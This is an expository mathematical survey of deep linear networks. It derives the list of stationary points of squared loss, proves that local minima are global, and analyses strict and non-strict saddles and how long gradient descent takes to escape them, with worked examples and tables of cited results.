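# Loss landscapes of deep linear networks: stationary points, and the convergence of empirical risk to population risk

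## What is a deep linear network, and what are its empirical and population risk?

A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions. Each layer of an ordinary network multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights, then passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function. A deep linear network only does the multiplications. Its layers therefore combine into a product of matrices, and it can compute only linear maps, the same maps that ordinary linear regression fits. Training it is still a nonlinear problem because the weights of different layers multiply one another. Theorists use the model because it is simple enough to solve and its training has some of the difficulties of real deep learning.

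Research on the loss of deep linear networks goes back to the 1980s. By then, simulations had led several researchers to believe that gradient descent on neural networks rarely suffers from bad local minima, but nobody had proved it analytically. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) studied the linear case because they could solve it. They knew that linear networks were considered uninteresting, since multiplying the layers together gives a network with no hidden layer. For one hidden layer, they described the whole error surface and showed that every local minimum is global. Later researchers have extended this description to more layers and studied how closely the loss on a finite sample matches the loss on the underlying distribution.

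### The two risks

Let the network have L ≥ 2 layers with weight matrices W_1 to W_L. The widths run from d_0, the number of inputs, to d_L, the number of outputs, and W_j has d_j rows and d_(j−1) columns. Write θ for all the weights together and p for their number. On an input x the network outputs

W_L ··· W_2 W_1 x = A x,

and A is the end-to-end matrix. A network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs has 200 weights, but its A has only 100 entries. The rank of A cannot exceed the smallest width. A hidden layer narrower than both input and output is a bottleneck, and it puts some linear maps out of reach. Without one, the network can compute any linear map from d_0 numbers to d_L numbers.

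The squared loss on an input x with target y is ½‖Ax − y‖². Zhou and Feng (2017), in *The Landscape of Deep Learning Algorithms*, average it in the two usual ways:

- population risk: the expectation of ½‖Ax − y‖² over a fresh pair (x, y) from the distribution that produced the data;
- empirical risk: (1/n) Σ_i ½‖Ax_i − y_i‖² over the n training samples.

Training can only minimise the second. Anyone who wants to use the network cares about the first.

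### One formula for both

Averaged squared loss involves the data only through second moments, meaning averages of products of two coordinates. Write Σ_xx for the average of xxᵀ, Σ_yx for the average of yxᵀ, Σ_xy for its transpose, and Σ_yy for the average of yyᵀ. Expanding the square gives

risk = ½ tr(A Σ_xx Aᵀ) − tr(A Σ_xy) + ½ tr Σ_yy,

where the trace tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose that Σ_xx is invertible, so that no input coordinate is a linear combination of the others. Setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives A Σ_xx = Σ_yx, and the solution is the least-squares map

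A* = Σ_yx Σ_xx^(-1).

This is ordinary linear regression. Completing the square around A* turns the risk into

risk = ½‖(A − A*) Σ_xx^(1/2)‖² + ½ tr(Σ_yy − Σ), with Σ = Σ_yx Σ_xx^(-1) Σ_xy.

The norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. We can check the formula by expanding its first term. The cross term is −tr(A Σ_xx (A*)ᵀ), which equals −tr(A Σ_xy), and the term without A is ½ tr Σ, which the constant cancels.

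Baldi and Hornik already gave the signal matrix Σ its meaning: it is the second-moment matrix of the best linear prediction A* x. Its eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ ... measure how much loss each independent component of the task accounts for. A network that always outputs zero has risk ½ tr Σ_yy, and learning component i takes ½λ_i off that. Say the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance and A* is diagonal with entries 3 and 1. Then the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, so the first component is worth 4.5 units of loss and the second only 0.5. (Conventions vary. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, use sums instead of averages and leave out the ½, which rescales every loss value but moves no stationary point.)

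The derivation works for any kind of average, so **the population and empirical risks are the same function of the weights, evaluated at the true moments and the sample moments respectively.** One such sample moment is (1/n) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ. A theorem about the shape of one risk therefore also holds for the other if the other's moments meet the theorem's conditions. For the empirical risk, Σ_xx can be invertible only with at least d_0 samples. With fewer, many maps minimize the empirical risk, and any of them can be used as A* in the first term.

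Under this formula, sampling error can only shift A*, change the curvature of the bowl around it, and raise or lower the whole surface. The first two changes are described by d_0 d_L + d_0(d_0 + 1)/2 numbers, however many layers the network has. The gap between the empirical and population risk can grow with the square of A's norm, so no finite bound on it holds for all weights at once. Zhou and Feng therefore limit the Frobenius norm of each layer to some R, which keeps the norm of A at or below R^L.

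### Stationary points and saddles

Gradient descent moves the weights in small steps against the gradient ∇f, the vector of first derivatives of the loss f. It stops wherever the gradient is zero, even if the loss there is high. To tell these points apart, we look at the Hessian H, the p × p matrix of second derivatives. If the gradient is zero at θ, a small step δ changes the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ, so the loss curves downward along any eigenvector of H with a negative eigenvalue.

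| Term | Condition at θ |
|---|---|
| Stationary (or critical) point | ∇f(θ) = 0 |
| Global minimum | f(θ) ≤ f(θ′) for every θ′ |
| Local minimum | f(θ) ≤ f(θ′) for every θ′ close enough to θ |
| Spurious local minimum | local minimum with a loss above the global minimum |
| Saddle point | ∇f(θ) = 0, but θ is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum |
| Strict saddle | saddle point where H has a negative eigenvalue |
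| Non-strict saddle | saddle point where H has no negative eigenvalue |
| Degenerate stationary point | ∇f(θ) = 0 and H has a zero eigenvalue |

The function v² − w² has a strict saddle at the origin, while w³ has a non-strict saddle at zero, where its first and second derivatives are both zero but a step to the left lowers its value. Every non-strict saddle is degenerate, since a Hessian with only positive eigenvalues would make the point a local minimum. But a degenerate point can also be a minimum. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) gives the example w⁴/4, whose second derivative is zero at its global minimum. The Hessian alone therefore cannot always distinguish minima from saddles.

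As a function of A, the risk has a single stationary point, A*. As a function of the weights it has more. With two layers, the derivatives with respect to W_1 and W_2 are

W_2ᵀ (A − A*) Σ_xx and (A − A*) Σ_xx W_1ᵀ.

Both gradients vanish when A = A*, but they can also vanish when the error A − A* is nonzero, because the factors of W_2 and W_1 that multiply it can make the products zero. For instance, if all the weights are zero, the gradient is zero no matter how bad the prediction is.

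### The smallest example

Take one input, one hidden unit and one output, and train the network to map 1 to 1. The weight matrices are then two numbers v and w, and the loss is

f(v, w) = ½(1 − vw)².

*On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) begins with this case. The derivatives of the loss with respect to v and w are −w(1 − vw) and −v(1 − vw). Both are zero only when vw = 1 or v = w = 0. The points with vw = 1 form a hyperbola with two branches, and all of these points are global minima because the loss there is zero. The loss is 0.5 at the origin, falls to 0.490 at (0.1, 0.1) and rises to 0.510 at (0.1, −0.1), so the origin is a saddle.

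The Hessian has rows (w², 2vw − 1) and (2vw − 1, v²). At the origin its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the origin is a strict saddle. On the hyperbola its eigenvalues are 0 and v² + w². The minima are degenerate because the loss does not change along the hyperbola, and the eigenvector for the zero eigenvalue is tangent to it.

The loss is not convex in the weights v and w. A convex function never rises above the line segment joining two points on its graph, but this loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and 0.5 at the origin, halfway between them. The model is linear in its input, and as a function of the product a = vw, the loss is the parabola ½(1 − a)², which is convex. The loss is also convex in w when v is held fixed. The problem is non-convex only because the two weights are multiplied together.

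With a third weight, the loss becomes ½(1 − uvw)² = ½ − uvw + ½(uvw)². This has no second-order terms, so the Hessian at the origin is the zero matrix and the saddle there is non-strict. Increasing each weight from 0 to 0.1 now lowers the loss only from 0.5 to 0.499. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that deeper linear networks have such saddles and called them "bad".

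### Why minima come in families

Double v and halve w, and the product stays the same. Every hidden layer of every deep linear network has this freedom. For the first hidden layer, choose any invertible d_1 × d_1 matrix P and replace W_1 by P W_1 and W_2 by W_2 P^(-1). The two changes cancel in the product,

(W_2 P^(-1)) (P W_1) = W_2 W_1,

so A is the same as before and so are both risks. If P is a multiple of the identity, the replacement merely rescales the two layers. Other choices change the basis in which the hidden layer represents the input.

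Global minima therefore form continuous families. In the 200-weight network above, suppose that A* is invertible. Then W_1 can be any invertible 10 × 10 matrix, as long as W_2 = A* W_1^(-1). These choices form an unbounded, 100-dimensional set of global minima. Minima in the same family compute the same map, but the curvature of the loss around them can be very different. On the hyperbola, the nonzero Hessian eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Reparameterisations of this kind change flatness without changing any prediction. Lejay and colleagues point out that this is partly why the popular idea that networks generalise well when they end up in flat minima remains contested.

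Setting P = −I, which flips the signs of two neighbouring layers, gives a short proof that the loss is non-convex at every depth of two or more. The flip turns one global minimum into another. At the midpoint between them both flipped layers are zero, so A = 0 and the risk is ½ tr Σ_yy, which is above the minimum whenever A* ≠ 0.

Rescaling also makes every stationary point degenerate, except possibly the origin. At any other stationary point, at least one layer is nonzero. Multiplying that layer by c and dividing a neighbouring layer by c moves the weights along a curve as c varies from 1, and the gradient is zero all along it. The Hessian therefore has a zero eigenvalue in the direction of the curve. Wendin and Altafini state the result without the exception, but in the two-weight example the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the origin is not degenerate. Degeneracy is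 a serious obstacle for statistics because the usual way of matching the stationary points of the empirical risk to those of the population risk requires an invertible Hessian.

### What the model can and cannot show

Deep linear networks are interesting because of how they learn. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found that their error plateaus for long periods and then drops suddenly, much as the error of nonlinear networks does. A deep linear network isn't needed to fit a linear map, since least squares does that directly, and Baldi and Hornik remarked that standard numerical routines for eigenvectors beat gradient descent on this problem.

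Even the two-weight example has a delay of this kind, and its length depends on the initial weights. If v = w at the start and gradient descent is followed in the limit of very small steps, the formulas in *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) show that the product vw takes 2.3 units of time to reach one half from 0.01, and 4.6 units from 0.0001. A single weight on the same task reaches one half from zero in 0.7 units. Nam and colleagues conclude that theorists should exhaust layered linear models before they turn to activation functions, because multiplying layers already produces many effects that seem to come from nonlinearity. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) uses the model to study in closed form how features first emerge in training.

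In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) also count deep linear networks among the field's most useful solvable cases, noting that their loss landscapes are dominated by saddle points and that the initial weights strongly influence the solution. But they place the frontier in models that are nonlinear in the data as well as in the weights, where they find many partial results and no unified framework.

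Extra linear layers add no expressive power, so a deep linear network cannot show why depth helps real networks represent complicated functions. It also cannot learn any pattern in the data that is not reflected in the second moments. For example, suppose two independent inputs are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. Neither input is correlated with the target, so Σ_yx, A* and Σ are all zero. A linear network of any depth can do no better than output zero for every input, while a small nonlinear network can represent the product exactly.

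## Are all stationary points global minima?

Not all stationary points are global minima. The point where all the weights are zero is a counterexample. Under squared loss, however, if Σ_xx is invertible, every local minimum is a global minimum and every other stationary point is a saddle. This is true at any depth and for any widths, for both the population and empirical risks.

The result was proved for one hidden layer in 1989 and for any depth in 2016, and later papers have mostly removed assumptions. The easiest way to understand it is through a complete list of the stationary points, which takes only a few lines to derive.

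### The complete list

The gradient with respect to W_j is

(W_L ··· W_(j+1))ᵀ (A − A*) Σ_xx (W_(j−1) ··· W_1)ᵀ,

where an empty product means the identity. At a stationary point this is zero for every layer, but the conditions for the first and last layers are enough to pin down A.

Since Σ_xx is invertible, the stationarity condition for W_1 becomes (W_L ··· W_2)ᵀ (A − A*) = 0. Multiplying on the left by W_1ᵀ gives Aᵀ(A − A*) = 0, so the columns of the error A − A* are orthogonal to the columns of A. If P is the orthogonal projector onto the column space of A, then P(A − A*) = 0 and PA = A, so A = P A*.

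Now take W_L and multiply its condition on the right by W_Lᵀ. This gives (A − A*) Σ_xx Aᵀ = 0. Substitute A = P A* and use A* Σ_xx (A*)ᵀ = Σ, and it turns into ΣP = PΣP. The right-hand side is symmetric, so ΣP is symmetric as well, and therefore ΣP = PΣ. A projector that commutes with Σ always projects onto a space spanned by eigenvectors of Σ. Write S for that set of eigenvectors and P_S for the projector. Inserting A = P_S A* into the trace formula for the risk gives

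A = P_S A*, with loss ½(tr Σ_yy − sum of λ_i over S).

At a stationary point, the network has learned each component of the task either completely or not at all. Eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero can be left out of S because A* produces no output in their direction.

Baldi and Hornik found this formula for one hidden layer, and it was derived with projectors for any depth by Lejay and colleagues, who also show that every set S no larger than the narrowest width k occurs at some stationary point. One such point has the rows u_iᵀA* in the first layer and the columns u_i in the last, where the u_i are the eigenvectors in S. The layers between pass these signals along unchanged, and all other weights are zero.

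This is a list of end-to-end matrices, and not every factorization of a listed matrix is a stationary point. In the two-weight example with loss ½(1 − vw)², the point (v, w) = (0, 1) has the same product as the saddle at the origin, but it is not stationary because the derivative with respect to v at that point is −1.

How long is the list? Suppose Σ has q positive eigenvalues, all different. The possible sets are the subsets with at most k elements, so there are

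C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + ... + C(q, k)

of them, where C(q, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of q. (Terms with i > q are zero.) Without a bottleneck this adds up to 2^q. Ten components give 1,024 stationary maps in a wide network and 176 in one with a hidden layer of width 3. Of those 176, 120 use the full rank of 3 and 56 have lower rank. Only one is a global minimum, namely the map that keeps the three largest eigenvalues.

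If some eigenvalues are equal, the stationary maps form continuous families, because they can use any direction within a shared eigenspace. Zhou and Liang (2017), in *Critical Points of Neural Networks*, worked this out for one hidden layer. The loss at a stationary point depends only on how many copies of each eigenvalue the network captures.

### A two-component example

If the inputs are white (Σ_xx = I), the targets are noiseless, and A* = diag(2, 1), then Σ = diag(4, 1) and tr Σ_yy = 5. The two components have four subsets.

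| Components learned | A | Loss | Hidden width 2 or more | Hidden width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 2.5 | saddle | saddle |
| second only | diag(0, 1) | 2 | saddle | saddle |
| first only | diag(2, 0) | 0.5 | saddle | global minimum |
| both | diag(2, 1) | 0 | global minimum | out of reach |

With a hidden layer of width 1, A has rank at most 1, so the network can't fit both components. Fitting the first reduces the loss by 2, while fitting the second reduces it by only 0.5, so diag(2, 0) is the global minimum. In a wider network, the same map is only a saddle.

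Baldi and Hornik were especially interested in autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input through a narrow hidden layer. For an autoencoder, A* is the identity and Σ equals Σ_xx. The global minimum is the projection onto the leading eigenvectors of Σ_xx, which is principal component analysis if the data have mean zero. The hidden units can represent the subspace spanned by these eigenvectors in any basis, and Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to end up with a fairly random-looking one. They thought this was why earlier simulations had found the work spread evenly over the hidden units, and why nobody had noticed the connection to principal component analysis.

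### From one hidden layer to any depth

Baldi and Hornik assumed that Σ was invertible with distinct eigenvalues, and argued that this was hardly restrictive because random matrices satisfy it with probability one. They also wrote that the main features of the landscape hold for several hidden layers, but gave no proof. Kawaguchi treated this as a conjecture and proved it 27 years later, for any depth and nearly any combination of widths.

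With one hidden layer, the gradient and the Hessian are enough to show that a point is not a local minimum. Deeper networks needed a new argument because they also have non-strict saddles, where the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. Kawaguchi handled these saddles by perturbing the weights slightly, without changing the loss, until the weight matrices had enough rank for the Hessian to distinguish them from local minima.

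Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, gave a simpler proof that every local minimum is global. They compared the deep network with a single matrix of rank at most k. Every local minimum of the deep problem has the same loss as some local minimum of the single-matrix problem, where all local minima are global. Their theorem doesn't require distinct eigenvalues, but it doesn't classify stationary points other than local minima. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2017), in *Global Optimality Conditions for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that stationary points that are not global minima are saddles in networks with more outputs than inputs, a case Kawaguchi had left out.

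Zhang (2019), in *Depth creates no more spurious local minima*, then proved the statement about local minima without any conditions on the data. In November 2026, Lejay and colleagues proved the whole classification geometrically, assuming only that the input matrix has full rank, so that Σ_xx is invertible.

| Result | Hidden layers | Conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldi and Hornik | one | d_0 = d_2, d_1 ≤ d_0; Σ_xx and Σ invertible; distinct eigenvalues of Σ | local minima are global, the rest are saddles |
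| Kawaguchi | any number | d_L ≤ d_0; Σ_xx and Σ_xy of full rank; distinct eigenvalues of Σ | the same |
| Lu and Kawaguchi | any number | input and target matrices of full row rank | local minima are global |
| Zhou and Liang | one | none | local minima are global; the rest are saddles if the output on the data is nonzero |
| Zhang | any number | none | local minima are global |
| Lejay and colleagues | any number | Σ_xx invertible | local minima are global, the rest are saddles with a descending path to a global minimum |

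Lejay and colleagues describe their assumptions as simpler than those in the existing literature. That is fair for the full classification at any depth, but Zhang had already analyzed local minima alone without any assumptions.

The conditions exclude cases people care about. With white inputs and the identity as target, all the eigenvalues of Σ are equal. If one output is always a copy of another, the target matrix does not have full row rank. If a sample has fewer examples than input coordinates, the empirical Σ_xx is not invertible, so only Zhang's result, among those for any depth, applies.

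### Why there is always a way down

If a stationary map P_S A* does not achieve the lowest loss its width allows, then either S contains a component with a smaller eigenvalue than one it leaves out, or S contains the components with the largest eigenvalues but has room for another. Lejay and colleagues construct a descending path for each case.

*Swapping.* Say S contains u with eigenvalue λ but not u′ with the larger eigenvalue λ′. Rotate u towards u′, so that at angle φ the projector uses cos φ · u + sin φ · u′ instead of u. The rank stays the same and the loss falls by

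½ sin²φ (λ′ − λ).

In the example with hidden width 1, this path leads from diag(0, 1) to diag(2, 0). The loss along it is 2 − 1.5 sin²φ, which falls from 2 to 1.25 at 45 degrees and to 0.5 at the end. The network cannot follow the straight line between the two matrices, because the midpoint diag(1, 0.5) has rank 2 and a hidden width of 1 limits the rank to 1.

*Adding.* If there is room for another component u with eigenvalue λ > 0, follow A(t) = (P_S + t² u uᵀ) A* from t = 0 to t = 1. In a two-layer network with an idle hidden unit, this means giving that unit incoming weights t uᵀA* and outgoing weights t u. The trace formula gives a fall in loss of

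(t² − t⁴/2) λ,

which grows steadily from 0 to λ/2 while the rank goes up by one. (Lejay and colleagues' own expression amounts to ½t²λ, which is correct only at the two ends, but their conclusion survives.) From diag(2, 0) in the wider network, the path is diag(2, t²), and the loss drops from 0.5 to 0.

A sequence of swaps and additions leads from any stationary map to the best one, and fewer such moves are left as the current set S improves. Baldi had already noticed in a companion paper, *Linear Learning* (1989), that saddles with lower loss have fewer directions of escape.

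The argument still has a gap, because these are paths of end-to-end matrices. To rule out a local minimum, we need a path that starts from the given weights, which may factor the matrix awkwardly. Lejay and colleagues only sketch this step. For two layers, we can complete it using an idea from Zhang.

Suppose that (W_1, W_2) is a local minimum, and first suppose that the columns of W_2 are linearly dependent. Then some nonzero vector w satisfies W_2 w = 0. Replace W_1 by W_1 + w vᵀ, where v is any small vector. The product W_2 W_1 doesn't change, so neither does the loss, and for small enough v the new point is still a local minimum. Its gradient with respect to W_2 must therefore be zero:

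(A − A*) Σ_xx (W_1 + w vᵀ)ᵀ = 0.

Subtracting the same equation with v = 0 leaves (A − A*) Σ_xx v wᵀ = 0 for every small v. Since w is not zero, (A − A*) Σ_xx = 0, so A = A* and the point is a global minimum.

Suppose that the columns of W_2 are independent, and let P be the projector onto the space they span. The earlier derivation also works for this P, so it projects onto d_1 eigenvectors of Σ. If one of them has a smaller eigenvalue than an eigenvector left out, let Q be the rotation by φ that turns the included eigenvector towards the omitted one. Replace W_2 by Q W_2 and W_1 by the best first layer for it, (W_2ᵀW_2)^(-1) (Q W_2)ᵀ A*. The product becomes Q P Qᵀ A*, which is the swapping path. At φ = 0 these formulas return the original weights, and the loss falls as φ increases from 0, which contradicts the assumption of a local minimum. The columns of W_2 must therefore span the same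 space as d_1 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so the point is a global minimum.

Zhang's reduction extends this to any depth. Cut the deep network at its narrowest layer and multiply out the matrices on each side, which leaves a two-layer network of hidden width k. At a local minimum of the deep network, Zhang proves by a longer version of the perturbation above that either A = A* or both halves have rank k. In the second case, any small change to the two halves can be produced by changing only W_1 and W_L. The two halves are then a local minimum of the two-layer network, and we have just seen that such a minimum is global. (If the narrowest layer is the input or the output, Zhang relies instead on an earlier theorem by Laurent and von Brecht.)

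We also have to rule out local maxima before we can call the remaining stationary points saddles. If A is nonzero, the loss is an upward-opening parabola in the scale of W_1, so rescaling W_1 in either direction raises the loss. If A = 0, tiny changes to the weights can make the product either δZ or −δZ for some nonzero matrix Z, and at least one of the two raises the loss.

Lejay and colleagues call a larger set containing all these stationary maps the critical *thalweg*, after the geological word for the line along the bottom of a valley. It consists of the maps P A* for any orthogonal projector P, whether or not P commutes with Σ. On this set, no linear transformation of the input before it enters the network can lower the loss. The set can be pictured in two dimensions using ρ, the size of the predictions relative to the targets, and θ, the angle between the two, treating each as one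 long vector. The loss is proportional to 1 − 2ρ cos θ + ρ², and the thalweg lies on the curve ρ = cos θ.

To see whether training ends up there, they ran gradient descent on two-layer networks with 200 hidden units. The inputs were 300 × 250 random matrices drawn from four kinds of distribution, and the targets were the inputs plus noise. After 2,000 steps, averaged over 50 runs, ρ and cos θ agreed to two digits in all four cases. For normally distributed inputs, both were 0.88. The loss was still falling, though more slowly, and no run had reached a saddle.

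The runs avoided the saddles, which fits the theory, but the evidence that they followed the thalweg is weaker. The equation ρ = cos θ only means that rescaling the predictions would not help, and many maps off the thalweg satisfy it. A stricter check is whether the matrix corresponding to P is symmetric. For normal inputs, the reported asymmetry is 0.000057 after division by 250², or about 3.6 before it. That is not small compared with the Frobenius norm of an exact projector of rank 200, which is about 14.

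### Telling a global minimum from a saddle

Every stationary point is either a global minimum or a saddle, and Yun and colleagues give a rank-based test to distinguish the two. They assume that Σ_xx and Σ_yx have full rank and, mainly for convenience, that the relevant eigenvalues of Σ are distinct. Let k again be the smallest width, counting the input and output layers.

- Without a bottleneck, a stationary point is a global minimum if and only if A has rank k.
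- With a bottleneck, A must have rank k, and the product of the layers above the bottleneck must also have columns that span the k leading eigenvectors of Σ.

Both conditions follow from the list. When A* has full rank, the rank of A is the number of components in S. In a wide network, only the complete set gives rank k, but with a bottleneck many sets of size k do, so the test must also check whether S contains the right components. In the example with hidden width 1, diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 1) both have rank 1, but only the first has its columns along the leading eigenvector.

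The test requires the full-rank assumption. If A* were diag(2, 0), the global minimum of a wide network would have rank 1, and the test would wrongly classify it as a saddle. The test also applies only at stationary points. In the original example, diag(2, 0.001) is very close to the saddle diag(2, 0) and has a loss of almost 0.5, even though it has full rank.

Yun and colleagues point out that one could run the test during training, whereas no efficient test of this kind exists for non-convex problems in general. The test is of limited use for a linear network, because anyone who can compute the eigenvalues of Σ can also compute the lowest possible loss, ½(tr Σ_yy − λ_1 − ... − λ_k), and compare the current loss with it. The result is more useful as a description of the landscape. In a network without a bottleneck, every saddle lies where the end-to-end matrix loses rank, so a region where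 that matrix has full rank contains no saddles.

### A region without saddles

Hardt and Ma (2016) had found such a region a year earlier in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*. They studied linear residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. All widths are equal, and layer j has the weight matrix W_j = I + V_j, where training adjusts V_j. The targets are a linear map of the inputs plus independent Gaussian noise, so that map is also the least-squares map A*.

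They prove that every stationary point of the population risk is a global minimum if it lies in the region where every V_j has spectral norm at most τ, for some τ < 1. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

The proof is short. Since V_j changes a vector by at most a fraction τ of its length, I + V_j cannot shrink any vector by more than a factor of 1 − τ, and so it is invertible. The gradient for each layer is the matrix (A − A*) Σ_xx with invertible matrices multiplied on either side. It can be zero only if A = A*. Keeping track of the factors gives a quantitative version, in which f is the risk, f_min its minimum and σ the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_xx:

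‖∇f‖² ≥ 2L (1 − τ)^(2L−2) σ (f − f_min).

(Hardt and Ma have 4L in place of 2L because their loss lacks the factor ½.) A high loss therefore guarantees a steep gradient, but the guaranteed steepness depends heavily on τ. If τ = 1/L, the factor (1 − τ)^(2L−2) stays above 0.135 at any depth. If τ = 0.5 and the network has ten layers, the factor is about 0.000004.

The region is useful only if it contains a global minimum. Hardt and Ma prove that it does if A* has a positive determinant and the network is deep enough. Some global minimum then has every V_j of norm at most (4π + 3γ)/L, where γ is the larger of |log σ_max| and |log σ_min|, and σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of A*. The constants are loose. For A* = diag(2, 1), the bound is below 1 only with 15 or more layers, but two layers are enough, because setting both to diag(√2, 1) gives each V_j a norm of 0.41.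 The three saddles in this example lie outside the region because each has at least one singular layer.

Yun and colleagues obtain the same theorem as a corollary of their rank test and remove the assumption of a positive determinant. This gains little inside the region, because every I + V_j there has a positive determinant, and so does their product. If A* has a negative determinant, as diag(2, −1) does, the region contains no global minimum and hence no stationary point. Hardt and Ma fix this by adding an extra input coordinate and requiring the network to flip its sign, which makes the target's determinant positive.

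The residual form shifts the coordinates without removing any saddles from the landscape as a whole. The point where all layers are zero is at V_j = −I, so small initial weights put the network near the identity instead of near that saddle. As Hardt and Ma note, the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent then stays inside the region. *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations* (2018) proves that this can prevent learning. For some target maps that are well approximated by products of near-identity layers, gradient descent from the identity fails to learn the map, even with a penalty for moving away from the identity.

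## Which saddle points slow training down?

Non-strict saddles slow training down most, and they occur only in networks with two or more hidden layers. Gradient descent moves away from a strict saddle exponentially fast along a direction of negative curvature. A non-strict saddle has no such direction, so the loss near it falls only at third order or higher. The gradient there is tiny, and training can stay on a plateau for a long time. A strict and a non-strict saddle can compute the same linear map but differ in how the layers factor it.

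### Three weights

The network with one weight in each of three layers and loss ½(1 − uvw)² already has both kinds. Its gradient is

−(1 − uvw) (vw, uw, uv),

which is zero when uvw = 1 and also whenever at least two of the weights are zero. The points with uvw = 1 are the global minima. The others form the three coordinate axes, where the network outputs zero and the loss is ½.

At (u, 0, 0), the only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one in v and w, which equals −u. The Hessian therefore has eigenvalues 0, |u| and −|u|, and the saddle is strict if u ≠ 0. With u = 1, moving v and w from 0 to ε lowers the loss by ε² − ½ε⁴. At the origin, where the Hessian is zero, moving one or two weights does not change the loss, and moving all three by ε lowers it by only ε³ − ½ε⁶. For ε = 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.0001 from (1, 0, 0) and about 0.000001 from the origin.

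So only one point on the three axes is non-strict. Escape is also slow from the strict saddles close to it, though. A saddle is strict if it has any negative eigenvalue, but the speed of escape depends on the size of that eigenvalue. At (0.001, 0, 0), the negative eigenvalue is just −0.001.

Let −μ be the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian at a strict saddle. Near the saddle, a gradient step of size η multiplies the displacement along the corresponding eigenvector by about 1 + ημ. With very small steps, a displacement δ grows like δ exp(μt) and reaches a fixed size after a time of about log(1/δ)/μ. Starting ten times closer to the saddle adds a constant delay of about log(10)/μ.

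Now start all three weights at ε. They stay equal, and each follows du/dt = u²(1 − u³). While u is small, this gives u = 1/(1/ε − t), which barely moves until t approaches 1/ε. Starting ten times closer now takes ten times as long. With two weights the equation is du/dt = u(1 − u²), and with four it is du/dt = u³(1 − u⁴). Integrating until the product of the weights reaches one half gives these times:

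| Starting value of each weight | Two weights | Three weights | Four weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | 5,000 |

The time training takes to escape a saddle depends on how many layers start small. If u starts at 1 and only v and w start at ε, the three-weight network is near a strict saddle and leaves it in logarithmic time. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved a law of this form for networks with smooth activation functions and a single output. When m layers start at scale ε and the rest at scale one, the escape time grows like log(1/ε) for m = 2 and like ε^(−(m−2)) for m ≥ 3, and the total depth changes only the constants.

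### One hidden layer

Kawaguchi proved that every saddle is strict with one hidden layer, assuming full-rank data and distinct eigenvalues of Σ. In *The Global Optimization Geometry of Shallow Linear Neural Networks*, Zhu, Soudry and colleagues (2018) proved this assuming only that Σ_xx is invertible. They first studied the loss with an added penalty that removes some stationary points without moving the minimum, then extended the result to the ordinary loss.

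The two cases from the earlier proof about local minima give a shorter argument. At a stationary point that is not a global minimum, the matrix E = (A − A*) Σ_xx is nonzero.

First suppose that the columns of W_2 are linearly dependent, so that W_2 h = 0 for some unit vector h. Choose vectors b and c with cᵀEb < 0. Add tβ h bᵀ to W_1 and t c hᵀ to W_2, where β is a positive number. Since W_2 h = 0, the product changes by t c hᵀW_1 + t²β c bᵀ. The first-order change in the loss is zero because the point is stationary, and the coefficient of t² is

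½‖c hᵀW_1 Σ_xx^(1/2)‖² + β cᵀEb.

The first term doesn't depend on β, so a large enough β makes the sum negative. The Hessian must then have a negative eigenvalue.

If the columns of W_2 are independent, the swapping path from that proof lowers the loss by about ½φ²(λ′ − λ) for a small angle φ, where λ and λ′ are the smaller and larger of the two eigenvalues. This decrease is also second-order in φ, and the gradient is zero at the starting point, so the saddle is strict.

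The first case depends on having only two layers. A new signal has to enter an idle hidden unit and leave it, which takes one change to W_1 and one to W_2. In a deeper network, the signal may have to pass through three or more layers that all block it.

### The full classification

Achour and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens under Kawaguchi's assumptions. Let r be the rank of A at a stationary point, which is the number of components in S, and let k again be the smallest width.

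Their criterion compares r with the ranks of partial products. Pick two layers i > j. Arrange the matrices in a cycle by placing Σ_xy between W_1 and W_L, and then remove W_i and W_j. Two blocks remain:

- the inner block W_(i−1) ··· W_(j+1);
- the outer block W_(j−1) ··· W_1 Σ_xy W_L ··· W_(i+1).

An empty product of weight matrices is the identity. At a stationary point, both blocks have rank at least r. The pair (i, j) is *tightened* if at least one of its blocks has rank exactly r, and the stationary point is tightened if every pair is.

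| Components learned | Rank of A | Tightened? | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| the k largest | k | does not matter | global minimum |
| any set other than the r largest | r ≤ k | does not matter | strict saddle |
| the r largest | r < k | no | strict saddle |
| the r largest | r < k | yes | non-strict saddle |

The rank condition measures spare capacity. Suppose we add a component by changing only layers i and j. Its signal must pass through both the inner and outer blocks along routes that the r learned components don't already use. If both blocks have rank above r, such routes exist, and a suitable change to the two layers lowers the loss at second order. When every pair is tightened, no change to two layers can do this. The proof of this half expands the loss in an arbitrary direction and shows that the second-order term is a sum of squares and therefore never negative.

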